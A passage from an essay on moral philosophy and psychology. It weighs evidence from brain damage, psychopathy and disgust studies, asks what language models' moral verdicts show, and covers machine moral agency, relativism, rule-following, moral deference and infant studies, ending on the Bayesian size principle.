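Other researchers later found a similar contrast when they used simple scenarios in which someone could gain by breaking a moral rule or hurting somebody. People whose brain damage occurred in childhood were more willing than others to do so, while those whose damage occurred in adulthood refused, as healthy people do. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation*, which describes a patient born with an abnormality in this region, notes that children often recover from brain injuries better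 than adults, but that the reverse seems true for damage to this region.

This is the best evidence for Blair's claim, because the children had loving homes, clear instruction and ordinary intelligence, and still did not learn. It also counts against the idea that exposure to good examples is enough for people. But the damage may have removed more than feeling. The two patients also did badly at a card game with no moral content, in which they had to learn from wins and losses to avoid the risky decks, so they may have lost a general ability to learn from good and bad consequences. The congenital study also mentions the possibility that other parts of the brain need a working ventromedial cortex to develop normally.

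If the right explanation is that a learner must mind other people's pain, a machine that minds nothing will fail to learn. If a learner needs only a signal that marks some outcomes as bad and changes its later behaviour, developers already supply such a signal when they fine-tune a model on rankings of better and worse replies.

### Psychopaths and playground rules

Psychopaths are persistently callous, manipulative and often antisocial, and they show little guilt or sympathy. They understand what is going on around them and can be very intelligent. If they couldn't tell moral wrongs from other kinds of wrong, this would be strong evidence that moral understanding depends on feeling.

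In the usual test, which comes from research on children, a researcher describes a misdeed and asks whether it would still be wrong if the person in charge allowed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* traces philosophers' interest in the test to the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel. Levy's *Psychopaths and blame* (2014) explains that children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that pulling someone's hair is wrong even with permission.

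In 1995 Blair gave a version of this test to ten incarcerated psychopaths and ten other incarcerated men. The psychopaths failed to separate the two kinds of rule. They tended to say that everything, even talking in class, was wrong whatever the authorities said. Blair had expected the opposite, that they would treat hurting people as a breach of the rules that somebody in charge could permit. The psychopaths also mentioned the victim's suffering less often when explaining why an act was wrong.

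Blair suggested that these men couldn't see the difference and, wanting to look reformed, gave the strictest answer every time. But men who could see the difference and also wanted to look reformed might have answered the same way, so the test as Blair gave it could not distinguish the two groups.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the test so that nobody could do well by condemning everything. They made 109 incarcerated offenders choose which acts were moral wrongs and which only broke a convention. The men's total psychopathy scores did not predict their performance, but some psychopathic traits did, and so did factors unrelated to psychopathy, such as IQ. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

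The later study is the better guide to whether psychopaths can classify wrongs, because it had five times as many people and did not reward strictness. However, a man could pass its test by knowing how other people sort these acts, even if he did not regard hitting as wrong himself. Psychopaths do seem to differ in what they personally regard as wrong. In *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011) asked 222 offenders how much they cared about five moral concerns. Those with higher psychopathy scores gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness, but not to respect for authority, loyalty or purity. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study in which some participants said whether they found an act acceptable and others said whether society would. Its results suggest that differences in personal standards and in knowledge of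 society's standards both contribute to the difference.

*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* offers another defence of Blair's theory. It argues that most dilemmas test abstract principles, which a clever person can apply without feeling anything. When its experiments separated judgements about frightening people from judgements about injuring them, psychopathic traits did affect the judgements of ordinary members of the public. This needs more testing, especially on people with a clinical diagnosis, but it suggests a problem where Blair's theory would predict one.

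The task itself may also be flawed. Its standard examples are things children do in a school playground. When researchers asked people online about a much wider range of harmful acts, participants did not treat all harm as wrong regardless of whether an authority allowed it. If ordinary adults don't draw the line where the task puts it, a psychopath's failure to do so is weak evidence of impaired moral judgement.

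Psychopathy is weaker evidence than early brain damage that people need emotion to learn morality, because many psychopaths have learned which acts other people call wrong. A psychopath who sincerely judged that hitting is wrong but was not moved at all would also be a counterexample to Hume's first premise. Hume's defenders usually answer that such a person is only repeating what others think, and one could suspect the same of a language model that calls an act wrong.

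### Disgust

Experimenters can also try to change healthy people's judgements by changing how they feel. Thalia Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel a flash of disgust whenever they read one ordinary word. They judged wrongdoing in stories to be worse when the text contained that word. Other researchers used bad smells, dirty desks or bitter drinks, and the idea that a bad smell makes people judge more harshly became widely known.

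Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) combined all 50 studies they could find, published and unpublished, on how disgust affects moral judgement. The average effect was only 0.11 standard deviations, much smaller than the average framing effect, and it disappeared after they corrected for journals' preference for positive results.

The result undermines some popular claims about how emotional moral judgement is. It is also mildly good news for human consistency, because a judge's verdict on Ana probably doesn't depend on whether the courtroom smells bad. It is much weaker evidence about whether anger at Ana causes people to condemn her, because the disgust in these experiments was unrelated to the acts people were judging. People may well be able to ignore a bad smell and still be unable to judge a betrayal without emotion.

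### What a language model's verdicts add

Language models show at most that a system can produce fitting moral verdicts by learning from people who feel. Many readers prefer the models' verdicts to a philosopher's, and there is no good evidence that the models feel anything. But they learned to produce those verdicts from text by people who were angry, ashamed or sorry when they wrote it, so the models don't show that anyone could have arrived at the verdicts without feeling.

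A model may be roughly comparable to the patients who were injured as adults. Emotions had shaped what those patients knew, and they kept enough of that knowledge to answer most questions normally. A model's judgements may likewise depend on the emotions of the people it learned from. A proper test of the claim about learning would need a system that had learned to judge without any help from creatures with feelings, and nobody has such a system.

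Models have so far not shown the patients' greater readiness to harm one person in order to save several, which one would expect if a lack of feeling directly shaped their verdicts. The models tested by Cheung, Maier and Lieder had a stronger omission bias than people, and those in Garcia and colleagues' moral Turing test were no more utilitarian than people. Training seems to affect models' verdicts more than any lack of feeling does. Developers' fine-tuning may have made them cautious, or they may have absorbed the aversion to harm common in human writing.

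A model might also contain something that works like an emotion. Keeping track of a character's guilt or fear helps a model predict what the character will say next, so researchers could plausibly find patterns inside the model that correspond to such states. They could then strengthen a pattern and see whether the model's verdicts became harsher or kinder. If the verdicts changed, something like emotion would be affecting the model's answers, as emotion is claimed to cause moral judgements in people. This would not show that the model felt guilt, because a system can use information about guilt without feeling guilty, as a novelist does when planning a murderer's confession.

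### Being answerable

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that something without feelings cannot be a moral agent, however well it behaves. A moral zombie is an imaginary creature that acts just like a good or bad person but has no experiences. Suppose one is standing on a woman's foot. She asks it to move because it is hurting her, and it does. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. She argues that software is in the same position, because it may hold "values" as a weighted list but nothing on the list matters to it.

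Véliz follows Hume in thinking that beliefs alone cannot motivate moral action. She also worries, on practical grounds that do not depend on Hume, that if we treat software as responsible for harm, the people who designed, bought and supervised it will escape blame and have less reason to be careful. Locking up a robot would only look like punishment, since confinement punishes only someone who values being free.

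Véliz wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, only program it differently. This part of her argument is out of date, because users now argue with language models all the time, and the models change their verdicts, often too easily. She could answer that an argument can change a model's output without mattering to the model. Her case would then depend on the claim that understanding a reason requires feeling its force, which Kantians deny.

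Véliz cites psychopaths as evidence that intelligence is not enough for moral agency. But psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, so if they are not full moral agents, sentience is not enough either. Véliz accepts this and claims only that sentience is necessary, because nobody could feel guilt or compassion without it.

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, reaches a similar conclusion from an example. Adam's father, a utilitarian philosopher, is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, he will probably live another ten years in poor health. If Adam tells them to stop, his father will most likely die, and his organs could save three people. Adam asks an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, follows its recommendation and sleeps well. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to work out his mortgage payments, and Charles, who follows a mechanic's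 advice about his car. According to Sparrow, Brian and Charles are being sensible, but Adam's thinking is too shallow for the decision he has to make.

Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues that a moral decision belongs to the person who faces it. If Adam comes to regret his choice, he will feel remorse for what he himself did, and he cannot pass that remorse on to the app. Sparrow also argues that moral advice gets some of its weight from the life of the person who gives it. Words that would be banal on a tea towel can be worth hearing from a woman who once had to make the same decision about her own father. A machine has no such life, and Sparrow cannot see how anyone could tell a wise machine from a foolish one.

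The second lesson seems too strong. We can often tell good advice from bad by examining it, whoever wrote it, and Sparrow grants that a book may help Adam to see his situation differently. His example is also a decision about the life of someone Adam loves. When a judge decides a stranger's case, we usually hope that the judge's own history will make no difference, yet the chances of Colombians seeking asylum in Miami depended heavily on which judge heard them.

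His point about remorse is harder to answer. If a court wrongly condemns Ana, she is owed an explanation and perhaps an apology, and words generated by software that is not sorry are not an apology. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and colleagues, 2025) reports that most critics who have considered the matter conclude that a human being must always be responsible for what machines do. A court could still use a machine on this view, but somebody would have to be able to answer for its verdicts. This requirement has no bearing on whether the verdicts are consistent or correct.

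An arbitrator can answer for an AI's draft award if she reads it, checks it against the documents and changes it when she disagrees. Her signature alone would not be enough. If she approves two hundred drafts a day without reading them, the losing builder can blame her, but she cannot tell him why he lost.

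## Philosophical arguments on whether morality is only what people are taught

People probably learn most of their reasons for moral judgments from others, and someone raised elsewhere might have learned different reasons and reached a different judgment. This does not show that morality is whatever a community teaches, although people often conclude that it does, because upbringing could explain every moral belief without making any of them true. It also does not show that a machine could learn morality from examples, which people often conclude next. Even if morality were only what a community teaches, there might be no set of examples that could convey it.

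### Does it matter where a belief came from?

The philosopher G. A. Cohen grew up in a communist home in Montreal and remained an uncompromising egalitarian. In his lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*, he asks whether he can reasonably go on believing something when he knows his upbringing explains why he believes it. He imagines identical twins who grow up apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Catholic. When they meet at twenty, neither has an argument the other hasn't heard. But each realises that if they had swapped homes, they would almost certainly have swapped religions. Cohen thinks this should make it harder for both to keep their convictions.

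Cohen found the same problem in his professional opinions. In 1961 he chose to study at Oxford over Harvard, mainly because Europe seemed more exciting than Massachusetts. Oxford philosophers taught him to separate analytic truths, which are true because of what words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), from synthetic truths, which depend on more than meaning. At Harvard, W. V. Quine taught that no such distinction exists. Cohen studied Quine's arguments and rejected them. Most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard accepted them, and he couldn't believe that this was an accident. He seemed to hold his view because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think the view is correct.

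Cohen sets out the difficulty as an argument:

1. It is not rational to believe one thing over a rival when you know that you lack good reason to prefer it.
2. You lack good reason to prefer it if you cannot justifiably believe that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival.
3. Many people can see that they hold a belief, and not its rival, because of their upbringing and not because they have better grounds.
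4. Therefore, those people's beliefs are irrational.

Cohen was not sure that the argument was sound, but he couldn't easily find the mistake. Boot's essay *Paradoxes of Conviction*, which borrows Cohen's title, calls the argument fallacious. A review in New Left Review finds the charge of irrationality strained, because few people would call their belief irrational on the grounds that a case they have not yet heard might be just as strong. But Cohen had heard Quine's case, and he could be fairly sure that Harvard's students knew an even better version.

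The political philosopher Brian Barry objected with an example that resembles many moral disputes. Two people see the same play and agree on its good and bad points, but weigh them differently and so disagree about how good it is. Neither seems irrational. Cohen replied that whether they are irrational depends on how they explain the difference. Someone who thinks she has better judgement than her friend can comfortably stick to her opinion, but if she admits that they differ only in background, it is odd for her to persist.

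Being taught a belief is not by itself a reason to doubt it. Cohen grants that a person who learned at school that the earth is round need not worry that flat-earthers would have taught him otherwise, since he can point to overwhelming evidence. Someone who learned that 7 × 8 is 56 can likewise check it by counting the tiles in seven rows of eight.

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, distinguishes causes of a belief that also support it from causes that don't. White remembers that his friend Tom's baby is named Owen, and this memory both causes and supports his belief that the baby is a boy. Cohen's wish to see Europe led him to study at Oxford rather than Harvard, which explains one of his beliefs but doesn't support it. White doubts that discovering such a cause is enough to undermine a belief. Often the belief is undermined by something else we learn at the same time, such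 as that equally capable people disagree. If everyone at Harvard had agreed with Oxford, Cohen would hardly have worried about where he had studied.

How someone came to hold a belief can weaken their reasons for holding it, even when nobody disagrees. Suppose a plantation owner's son discovers that his father paid the tutors to teach that slavery was just. The tutors would have taught this whether or not it was true, so the son no longer has a reason to trust them on the subject, even if he has never met an opponent of slavery.

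This kind of argument therefore threatens some moral beliefs much more than others. A woman who condemns slavery today can admit that she might have defended it if she had grown up in a slaveholding family in 1800. She can also point out that slaveholders made false claims about the people they enslaved and profited from believing them. Her position is fairly close to that of the person who believes the earth is round. Cohen's strict egalitarianism is less secure, because he concedes that a more moderate view could have been equally well supported.

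### Benedict and Harman on relative truth

On the constitutive reading, a community's teaching makes a moral judgement true. The anthropologist Ruth Benedict defended a similar view in *Anthropology and the Abnormal* (1934), where she called morality "a convenient term for socially approved habits".

One of Benedict's examples came from the island of Dobu in Melanesia, where people feared poisoning so much that no woman left her cooking pot unattended. Men there sometimes ran amok with knives, and their neighbours kept out of the way and expected them to be all right the next day. The man everyone considered crazy was cheerful and liked working and helping others. Benedict also described a chief of the Kwakiutl, on the Pacific coast of North America, whose sister and niece failed to return from a journey. He asked his warriors whether he or someone else should do the mourning. They went out,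 killed seven men and two children in their sleep, and "felt good" when they got home.

Benedict's portraits may be one-sided. The anthropologist Helen Codere later objected that they left out the friendly side of Kwakiutl life. Even if accurate, they show only that different societies approve of different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised 2026) calls this descriptive relativism and distinguishes it from metaethical relativism, the view that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to a group's traditions, convictions or practices. To get from the first to the second, relativists usually add that reasoning cannot settle the deepest disagreements. Objectivists, who think that moral judgements are true or false for everyone, reply that at least one side has usually made a mistake about facts or logic, often out of prejudice or self-interest.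 For example, a Dobuan who guards his food because he thinks his neighbours want to poison him may share our values and disagree with us only about what his neighbours intend.

In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) gives a more careful argument for relativism, based on two assumptions. The first is that a moral demand applies to a person only if she accepts it, or would accept it if she knew the facts and reasoned properly. The second is that two people can accept different demands even if neither is ignorant or irrational and they share no deeper demand that explains the difference. His examples include a professional criminal who has no qualms about killing for gain and is neither confused nor mentally ill. It follows that some people are subject to moral demands that do not apply to others.

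Harman compares "wrong" to "tall". Someone can be tall for a man but short for a basketball player, so asking whether he is tall makes sense only with a comparison in mind. Similarly, Harman thinks an act is wrong only in relation to a set of moral demands, which come from tacit agreements among people who live together. In a 1975 paper, he argued that this explains why most people consider harming someone worse than failing to help. Rich and poor both benefit from an agreement not to harm each other, but the rich would gain little from one that required everyone to help.

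Most critics attack Harman's first assumption. They think a demand not to kill applies to the criminal whether or not anything could move him to obey it. In *Relativism Truth and Testing*, Harman imagines invulnerable Martians landing on Earth to find out who shares his intuition. The Martians care nothing for human beings and have no reason to refrain from harming them. Someone who thinks it would still be wrong of the Martians to harm us is probably not a relativist of Harman's kind.

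### The abolitionist in a slave society

If "right" means "what my society teaches", then an abolitionist in a society that teaches that slavery is right says something false when she calls it wrong, and her claim stays false until the teaching changes. In *Answering Moral Skepticism*, Kagan explains that under relativism, if the code of the relevant society permits an act, anyone who denies that it is permissible is "simply mistaken". On this view, the end of slavery would also have been a change in morals but not an improvement.

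Relativists can answer that a society's code consists of its fundamental standards, which its members may misapply. Many American abolitionists appealed to the Declaration of Independence, which says that all men are created equal. They could have been right about what their country's principles implied even if most of their neighbours disagreed. But this answer helps only reformers whose society already holds principles that support their cause. In 1861 Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the Confederacy, said that its government rested on the principle that Black people were not the equals of white people. An abolitionist there could not have used that principle to argue against slavery.

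A relativist could reply that Stephens's principle depended on false beliefs about race, and that the true code is the one that reasonable and well-informed members of the society would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions why only members should count, rather than all reasonable and well-informed people. If everyone counts, the view is barely relativist. Harman's tacit agreements face a similar difficulty. Nobody asked enslaved people to agree to the Confederacy's rules, and even when people with little power go along with an arrangement out of prudence, it is hard to see why that would give it moral authority over them.

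Another reply is that the truth of a moral judgment depends on the standards of the person making it. We can then truly say that slavery was wrong even in a society that approved of it, and so can an abolitionist in that society, if she judges by her own standards or those of her church. But a slaveholder can also truly say, by his standards, that slavery is permissible. The two then no longer seem to disagree, much as people in different countries don't disagree when each correctly reports what their own law allows.

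This objection does not refute every form of relativism, and a relativist can accept that some reformers were wrong by the standards of their day. But many of us are more confident that those abolitionists were right than we could be of any premise in an argument for relativism. The objection is strongest against the simple version, in which the majority's current opinion settles what is right. That is also the only version on which an opinion survey would be enough to measure a machine's bias, because on the others, most people could be misapplying their society's fundamental standards.

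### Is, ought and the open question

Hume remarked that writers on morality tend to move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how they got there. Take the following inference:

- Ana's community teaches that people must keep their promises.
- Therefore, Ana ought to have kept hers.

An argument from what communities teach to what people ought to do needs a further premise, such as "people ought to do what their community teaches". That premise is itself a moral claim, and no survey of what communities teach could establish it.

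In 1964, the philosopher John Searle tried to derive an "ought" from facts alone, using a promise as his example. If Jones says "I promise to pay you five dollars", he has made a promise. Promising places him under an obligation, so he ought to pay. Critics replied that the conclusion follows only for someone who already accepts that promises are binding. An outsider could accurately describe the practice of promising, including what its participants count as an obligation, without agreeing that anyone ought to take part.

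Hume showed that we cannot deduce a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. This doesn't settle whether there are moral truths, and facts still matter to morality. Anyone who accepts emergencies as an excuse, for example, will judge Ana differently because she spent Saturday at the hospital.

In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore made a related argument about definitions. Anyone who understands the word "bachelor" knows there is no point in asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But a person can understand "right" and still ask, "My community teaches that this is right, but is it?" Since the question remains open, "right" does not mean "what my community teaches". Moore made the same objection to defining "good" as "pleasant" or as any other natural property.

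The argument is good evidence about what the words mean, but two words with different meanings can refer to the same thing. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. A relativist could therefore say that rightness is a matter of social teaching, even if the word "right" doesn't mean that. Harman goes further and proposes changing how we use moral words. He compares this to how Einstein revised "mass" and "simultaneous" after finding a false assumption in how physicists used them.

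### What else could make a verdict true

Moral realists hold that at least some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, just as 7 × 8 = 56 is. This easily explains how an abolitionist could be right before most people agreed with her. But realists then have to explain how anyone comes to know such truths. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that evolution makes this difficult. Natural selection would have favoured creatures who cared for their children whether or not doing so was good. If moral truths are independent of us, it would be a remarkable coincidence for evolution to have pushed us towards them. The same argument applies to upbringing if a community teaches whatever holds it together.

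Realists answer that the match between our moral beliefs and the moral truth need not be a coincidence. If it is good for creatures like us to survive and cooperate, the evolutionary pressures that made us value these things also led us towards the truth. Street objects that this answer assumes the moral claims whose reliability is in question. Realists can reply that we cannot check any faculty without relying on it somewhere. For example, we test our eyesight partly by looking. But touch and successful predictions also support what we see, and moral judgement has much less support of that kind.

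Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on what people would accept under suitable conditions, not on what they were taught. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every set of rules permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Enslaved people could reasonably reject rules that permitted slavery, so slavery was wrong even where everybody in authority taught the opposite. Similarly, someone who has been promised something could reasonably reject a rule that let people break their promises whenever something more enjoyable came up.

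Scanlon's account then depends heavily on what "reasonably" means. If a reasonable person already gives everyone's interests fair weight, critics can say that Scanlon has assumed the morality he set out to explain. If a reasonable person only has to be consistent and know the facts, people who start with different values may accept different rules. Street, also a constructivist, accepts that what someone should value could depend on the values they start with, which is fairly close to Harman's view.

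### The eleventh case

Suppose the relativist is right and the community's code is the whole truth about promises. A pupil would still have to work out what the code is. Here are ten verdicts from a teacher, followed by a new case:

| Case | Why the person broke a promise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | A concert, a football match, a hangover, boredom, rain, a better invitation | Wrong |
| 7 | Her child broke an arm | Not wrong |
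| 8 | His father had a heart attack | Not wrong |
| 9 | Her neighbour's kitchen caught fire | Not wrong |
| 10 | His friend took an overdose | Not wrong |
| 11 | A stranger collapsed in the street | ? |

Suppose a teacher gives two pupils ten verdicts on when it is wrong to break a promise. One pupil concludes that it is wrong unless somebody in serious danger needs help. The other concludes the same, but makes the exception only for people the pupil knows. Both rules fit all ten verdicts, but only the first allows breaking a promise to help a stranger. The teacher could add an eleventh verdict about strangers, but the pupils might then differ over whether to break a promise for an injured dog or an enemy.

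In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke found a deeper problem in Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule. He describes someone who has never added a number as large as 57, and invents an operation called "quus", which gives the same results as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The problem is to explain what makes it true that she has always meant plus and not quus. All her past answers fit both. Any instructions she gave herself, such as "count both piles together", contain words that could have similarly odd meanings. She may be disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57, but people are also disposed to make mistakes, and a disposition determines only how she would answer, not how she ought to.

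The two pupils want to know which rule their teacher meant, but Kripke asks whether she meant one rule rather than the other at all. If she had never thought about strangers, perhaps nothing in her mind determined which rule she was teaching. Wittgenstein, as Kripke reads him, concludes that no fact about an individual, taken alone, settles what she means. On this view, we say that someone means addition by "plus" when her answers agree with those of the people around her.

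Agreement about how to use "plus" settles only which question people are asking, so it doesn't bring back the constitutive reading, in which the community decides what is right. If everybody began to answer "5" to "68 plus 57", they would have changed the meaning of the word, and 68 tiles and 57 tiles would still come to 125. A realist can say that agreement about how to use "wrong" likewise settles only what the word means, not which acts are wrong.

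People who think machines can learn morality usually reply that children face the rule-following problem too. Children hear a limited number of moral verdicts, which fit countless rules, yet most grow up able to judge cases that nobody discussed with them. If the problem showed that machines cannot learn morality from examples, it would also show that children cannot.

The reply rebuts the claim that learning from examples is impossible, but it gives much less support to the claim that a machine will learn what we meant. Children probably agree about the eleventh case because they already see the same things as similar, perhaps partly from birth, and because adults correct their mistakes. A pupil who saw friends and strangers as no more alike than people and furniture could get all ten cases right and still leave the stranger on the pavement.

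### Taking a verdict on trust

Parents and teachers give children examples and also tell them outright that some things are wrong, and adults ask each other for moral advice. Alison Hills (2009) argued that something is missing when a person takes the answer on trust. In one of her examples, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has begun to realise that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend who is usually reliable about such things, and when the friend says that eating meat is wrong, she believes it.

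Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, if it is. But Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which Hills describes as a set of abilities. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow someone else's explanation, explain it in her own words and reach the verdict from the reasons. She can also do this for similar cases in which the reasons differ slightly. If Eleanor's friend objected to eating meat because of factory farms, Eleanor would not know what to think about eating an animal hit by a car.

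Hills thinks that understanding matters because people need it to act for the right reasons and to justify themselves to others. We therefore have strong reasons not to settle moral questions as we settle train times, by taking someone's word, even when that word is reliable. Rosen's *Jerry Cohen an appreciation* describes an early paper in which Cohen made a similar point about justification. Cohen thought it inconsistent to say "I believe this as a Catholic", because a person's role can help explain where her belief came from but cannot justify it.

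Paulina Sliwa defended moral deference in 2012. People often ask a friend what they should do when a decision is hard, or when they have so much to gain that they don't trust their own judgement. This seems sensible, and it can show that they care about doing right. Some deference looks strange, such as when a grown man needs a friend to tell him that slavery is wrong. Sliwa argues that his fault is failing to see something so obvious, and that once he is in doubt, asking is much better than guessing.

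Hills could be right about what Eleanor lacks while Sliwa is right that Eleanor did nothing wrong by asking. They still disagree about what someone should do when she has both a reliable friend and time to think. Hills would want her to think the question through herself. That seems right for questions she will face again, because new cases will differ in ways her friend didn't mention. For a single urgent decision, having a reliable answer probably matters more than understanding why it is right.

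A person who always defers also depends on her choice of adviser, and Cohen would point out that this choice probably comes from her upbringing. If two advisers she trusts equally disagree about the promise-breaker who stopped for a stranger, she must weigh their reasons herself or ask a third person.

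## Studies of children and cultures: how much of moral judgement is taught

Most adults would excuse someone who broke a promise because they stopped to help a stranger who had collapsed in the street, even if every excuse they heard as children involved family or friends. Moral nativists explain this kind of agreement by saying that part of moral judgement is inborn. Their opponents think children work out how to judge such cases from what they see and hear, using the same abilities they use to learn what "dog" means.

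### The argument from too little teaching

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children pick up grammar from too little evidence to be learning it from scratch. The philosopher Susan Dwyer, the legal scholar John Mikhail and the psychologist Marc Hauser have argued something similar about morality:

1. Children come to draw a certain moral distinction.
2. To learn it from experience alone, they would need a certain kind of evidence.
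3. They don't get that evidence.
4. Therefore, something inborn must help them draw it.

In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), Mikhail proposed describing moral knowledge with the concepts and models that Chomsky used for language. Nativists often cite the doctrine of double effect, because few parents explain to their children what it requires. Someone who judges by it must distinguish a person's goal from the means to it and from its side effects, and recognise which kinds of contact count as an assault.

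Hauser, Mikhail and their colleagues asked about 5,000 website visitors for their moral judgements. Roughly 85% thought it permissible to divert the runaway trolley, but only about 12% thought it permissible to push a man into its path. Most of those who judged the two cases differently could not give a reason that explained the difference. Nativists compare these people to native speakers, who can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to name the rule it breaks.

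This shows that people have moral knowledge they can't put into words, but people can also learn things they can't explain, as most do when they learn to keep a bicycle upright. The visitors were also mostly adults from English-speaking countries, who had had decades to learn. And Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which people see two such cases changes how differently they judge them, which is a problem for the idea of a fixed grammar. Nativists can reply that people also make mistakes when they speak, even though they know the grammar of their language.

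The third premise is the weakest. To show that children lack the evidence, someone would have to record what they hear and see for several years, then check those recordings for the distinction in question. Even linguists have struggled to do this for grammar. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz reviewed the best-known linguistic examples in 2002 and found none that was well supported.

Chomsky also proposed that languages share inborn principles with a few settings, called parameters, that vary between them. A moral version might say that everyone is born with a rule against harming members of the group, and that each culture sets who belongs to the group. Rex and Abrantes (2016), in *Moral Nativism*, found little evidence that moral judgements follow this model. But they thought that people learn some moral rules more easily than others, which suggests that the brain is somehow prepared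 to learn them. This is a much weaker form of nativism, in which people are still taught most of their morality.

### Rules that the boss can't change

Dwyer's own example was the distinction young children draw between moral rules and conventions in the test that Blair adapted for psychopaths. In one set of interviews, Turiel and his colleagues told children about a school that let pupils take off their clothes and another that let them hit each other. Most children between five and eleven thought the first school was entitled to its rule and the second was not. A five-year-old boy said the boss of a school could decide about clothes because he was in charge, but couldn't allow hitting because it makes people unhappy.

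This is evidence against the crudest version of the view that morality is what people are taught, in which children only absorb what the adults in charge tell them. If so, they should have accepted the boss's permission to break either rule.

Dwyer argued that children could hardly have learned the distinction, because parents scold them in much the same way for hitting and for bad manners. But Larry Nucci and Turiel observed preschools and found that children objected when someone hit them or took a toy, and mostly left breaches of school rules to the teachers. A child who hits someone therefore sees the victim cry or complain, while a child who talks at the wrong time sees only an annoyed teacher. Children may well learn the distinction from these reactions, though they would have to care about the crying or at least notice that it matters.

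People in different cultures also draw the line between morality and convention in different places. Richard Shweder and his colleagues interviewed children and adults in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar and found that many considered it a grave wrong for a son to eat chicken the day after his father's death. They did not see this as a local custom that people could agree to change, although an American would probably think the son had harmed no one. A 2015 study of seven societies by Daniel Fessler and his colleagues found that adults often judged harmful acts less severely if the acts had happened long ago or far away, or if an authority had said they were acceptable. So the boy's view of the boss's powers may partly depend on where he grew up.

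### Infants and helpers

Babies have had less time to learn than schoolchildren. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that tried to climb a hill. A second shape pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. The researchers then offered the babies the second and third shapes, and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the one that had helped the climber. Many people took this as evidence of an inborn moral sense.

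A much larger test did not find a preference for the helper. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, by Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, combined results from 37 laboratories on five continents. The researchers tested 1,018 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months and could use the results from 567. Of those who saw the hill scene, 49.34% chose the helper, almost exactly the rate expected by chance. In a version without a living climber, 55.85% preferred the shape that pushed an object up, which was also not clearly different from chance.

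*Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* took account of this failure and still found a preference. It combined 181 results from 4,036 infants and toddlers and estimated that 64% prefer characters who help, comfort or share fairly. Chance can't easily explain the gap between that estimate and the 49% found with the hill scene. If the true rate were 64%, a result that low would occur less than once in a million tries, even if only half of the 567 infants saw the scene. So either the hill scene doesn't bring out the preference, or the 64% estimate is too high.

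There is some evidence for both. Larger studies in the analysis found smaller effects, as would be expected if small studies with exciting results were more likely to be noticed. The analysis found no sign of publication bias, but an earlier one by Margoni and Surian found signs of it. That earlier analysis also found larger effects for scenes of giving and taking than for scenes of helping and hindering.

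Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed infants a scene in which a toy bear drops its ball. One rabbit always rolls the ball back and another always runs off with it. Of the 24 infants who watched on a video call, 22 then looked longer at the helpful rabbit. They looked at it for about 10 seconds on average, compared with 6.6 for the other.

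The preference became much less clear when a rabbit's behaviour changed. In a second experiment, one rabbit acted the same way four times and then did the opposite once, while the other always helped or always hindered. Infants spent 54% of their looking time on the rabbit that had helped more, which was not reliably above half, though another analysis of the same data did find a preference. When the inconsistent act came first, they showed no preference. If infants do evaluate others, they don't seem able to discount a single act that doesn't fit the rest.

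It isn't clear that looking longer at a helper is a moral judgement. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) points out that many earlier results could also be explained by infants taking help as a sign that the helper has a good relationship with the character being helped. An infant could notice that relationship without approving of the helper.

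Eleven-month-olds have also had nearly a year of adults handing back the toys they drop. Alessandra Geraci and her colleagues reported in 2025 that babies about five days old looked longer at animated scenes of helping than of hindering. If other laboratories can repeat this result, learning will be a poor explanation of the preference, but looking longer at helping would still be very different from judging that Ana should have helped her brother.

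### Learning a narrow rule from a few examples

The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues offer an alternative to the moral grammar theory. They argue that children can learn subtle moral distinctions from a few examples, using a general method of statistical inference that also works for learning what words mean.

Suppose a friend has one die with 10 sides and another with 20. She secretly picks one, rolls it five times and reports 3, 7, 2, 9 and 4. Either die could have produced these numbers, but the 20-sided one would probably have rolled something above 10 by now. The same holds for rules. If a rule covers a certain number of kinds of case ("size"), and each example is equally likely to be any of them, the probability of a particular set of n examples is

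P(examples | rule) = (1/size)ⁿ

This is the size principle. If a narrow rule covers 10 kinds of case, a wide rule covers 20, and five examples fit both, the narrow rule is favoured by

(1/10)⁵ ÷ (1/20)⁵ = 2⁵ = 32 to 1

A learner should multiply this by how plausible the rules seemed beforehand. Someone who first thought the wide rule four times as likely as the narrow one would now think the narrow one eight times as likely.

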